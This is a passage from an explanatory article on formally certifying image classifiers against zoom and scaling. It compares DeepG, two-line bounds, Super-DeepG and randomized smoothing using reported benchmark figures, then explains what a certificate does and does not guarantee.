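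Balunović and colleagues certified scaling of ±20% for a three-layer network with 9,618 neurons on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Of the images the network labelled correctly without a zoom, DeepG certified 70.8%, compared with 19.1% for plain intervals. A random search found a label-changing zoom for 11.2%, so 18% remained undecided.

How a network is trained affects how many images a verifier can certify. For shifts of up to two pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 12% of images for an ordinarily trained network and 77% for one trained on both shifted images and adversarial noise. Training on noise helps because the gap between the lines that bound each pixel's value acts like noise on that pixel, though such training does little against spatial attacks by itself.

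### Tighter lines and faster proofs

Two upper lines can follow a bend better than one. In the last row of the table, the program uses whichever of two upper lines is lower at each m, and the excess over the true value nearly disappears at both ends. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two lines on each side. For scaling, the relative gain over single lines peaked at a magnification of 1.25. Beyond that, a second line helped less because the pixel curves had so many bends.

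The test used 50 MNIST digits, with 30 minutes for each and no splitting of the range. On a network with two convolutional layers, at a scaling setting of 1.3, two lines raised the share of certified digits from 0% to 10%. Another 4% had a zoom that caused an error, and the remaining 86% were undecided. On a six-layer network without convolutions, neither version certified any digit, but the tighter lines were still useful because they raised the share with a proven error from 24% to 78%.

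*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which instead makes the single lines much faster to calculate. The aircraft maker Airbus and the French research centre ONERA released the system in April 2026, aiming to verify networks that detect runways during landing. The tightest fitted line always touches at least one sampled value, so Super-DeepG can try each sample in turn and calculate the best slope directly, without the general optimisation software that DeepG uses. It also replaces DeepG's repeated splitting with a fixed set of subdivisions, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once.

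The results for scaling, on 100 images from each dataset, were:

| Images | Magnification range | Correct without zoom | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 to 1.02 | 100% | 98% in 4.25 s | 99% in 0.16 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 79% | 69% in 248 s | 75% in 0.83 s |
| TinyImageNet | 0.98 to 1.02 | 59% | Too slow to run | 36% in 4.34 s |

Cohen and colleagues print the ranges as −2 to 2 and −1 to 1, which are percentages in DeepG's notation. The times are per image. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

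The network for TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, has five convolutional layers and two others. Nobody had trained it to resist geometric changes, so certifying 36 of the 59 images it labelled correctly is a strong result. But the zoom ranges are tiny. A 2% zoom moves the content at the edge of a TinyImageNet image by about 0.6 pixels, and a 1% zoom on CIFAR-10 moves it by about 0.15 pixels.

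For wide ranges, smoothing has so far worked better. In tests reported in *TSS*, DeepG certified 85% of MNIST digits for scaling of ±30% but none of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Smoothing certified 97.2% of the digits and 58.8% of the photographs.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to only one image. Even if 26.4% of test photographs have one, each new photograph must be checked separately and may not be certifiable. The method in *TSS* takes about 200 to 2,000 seconds per photograph, which is too slow for a website that screens uploads.

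The proofs here also assume a centred zoom with bilinear interpolation, applied to the picture that the classifier would otherwise receive. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an off-centre crop, Lanczos interpolation or an optical zoom. It probably doesn't cover Hu and Shi's crops either, even at m = 1.1, because those seem to come from the original photograph and not from the classifier's input.

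Smoothing guarantees only the label chosen by a vote over noisy copies of the image, so running the network once without noise gives no guarantee. The vote shares are also estimated from a finite number of copies, so *TSS* allows an error probability of 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues want guarantees that hold without exception, so they rule out smoothing. DeepG and Super-DeepG provide such guarantees, but only for much smaller networks or narrower ranges.

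A certificate does not show that its range was well chosen. In *TSS*, for example, the lower half of the range covers pictures with a black border rather than real views from further away.

A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. If a classifier mislabels the snail photograph as "isopod", a certificate for that label can still be valid. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by counting only images whose predicted label matches the test set's label, but it still relies on that label staying correct throughout the range. The desk photograph's label is no longer correct at m = 8.
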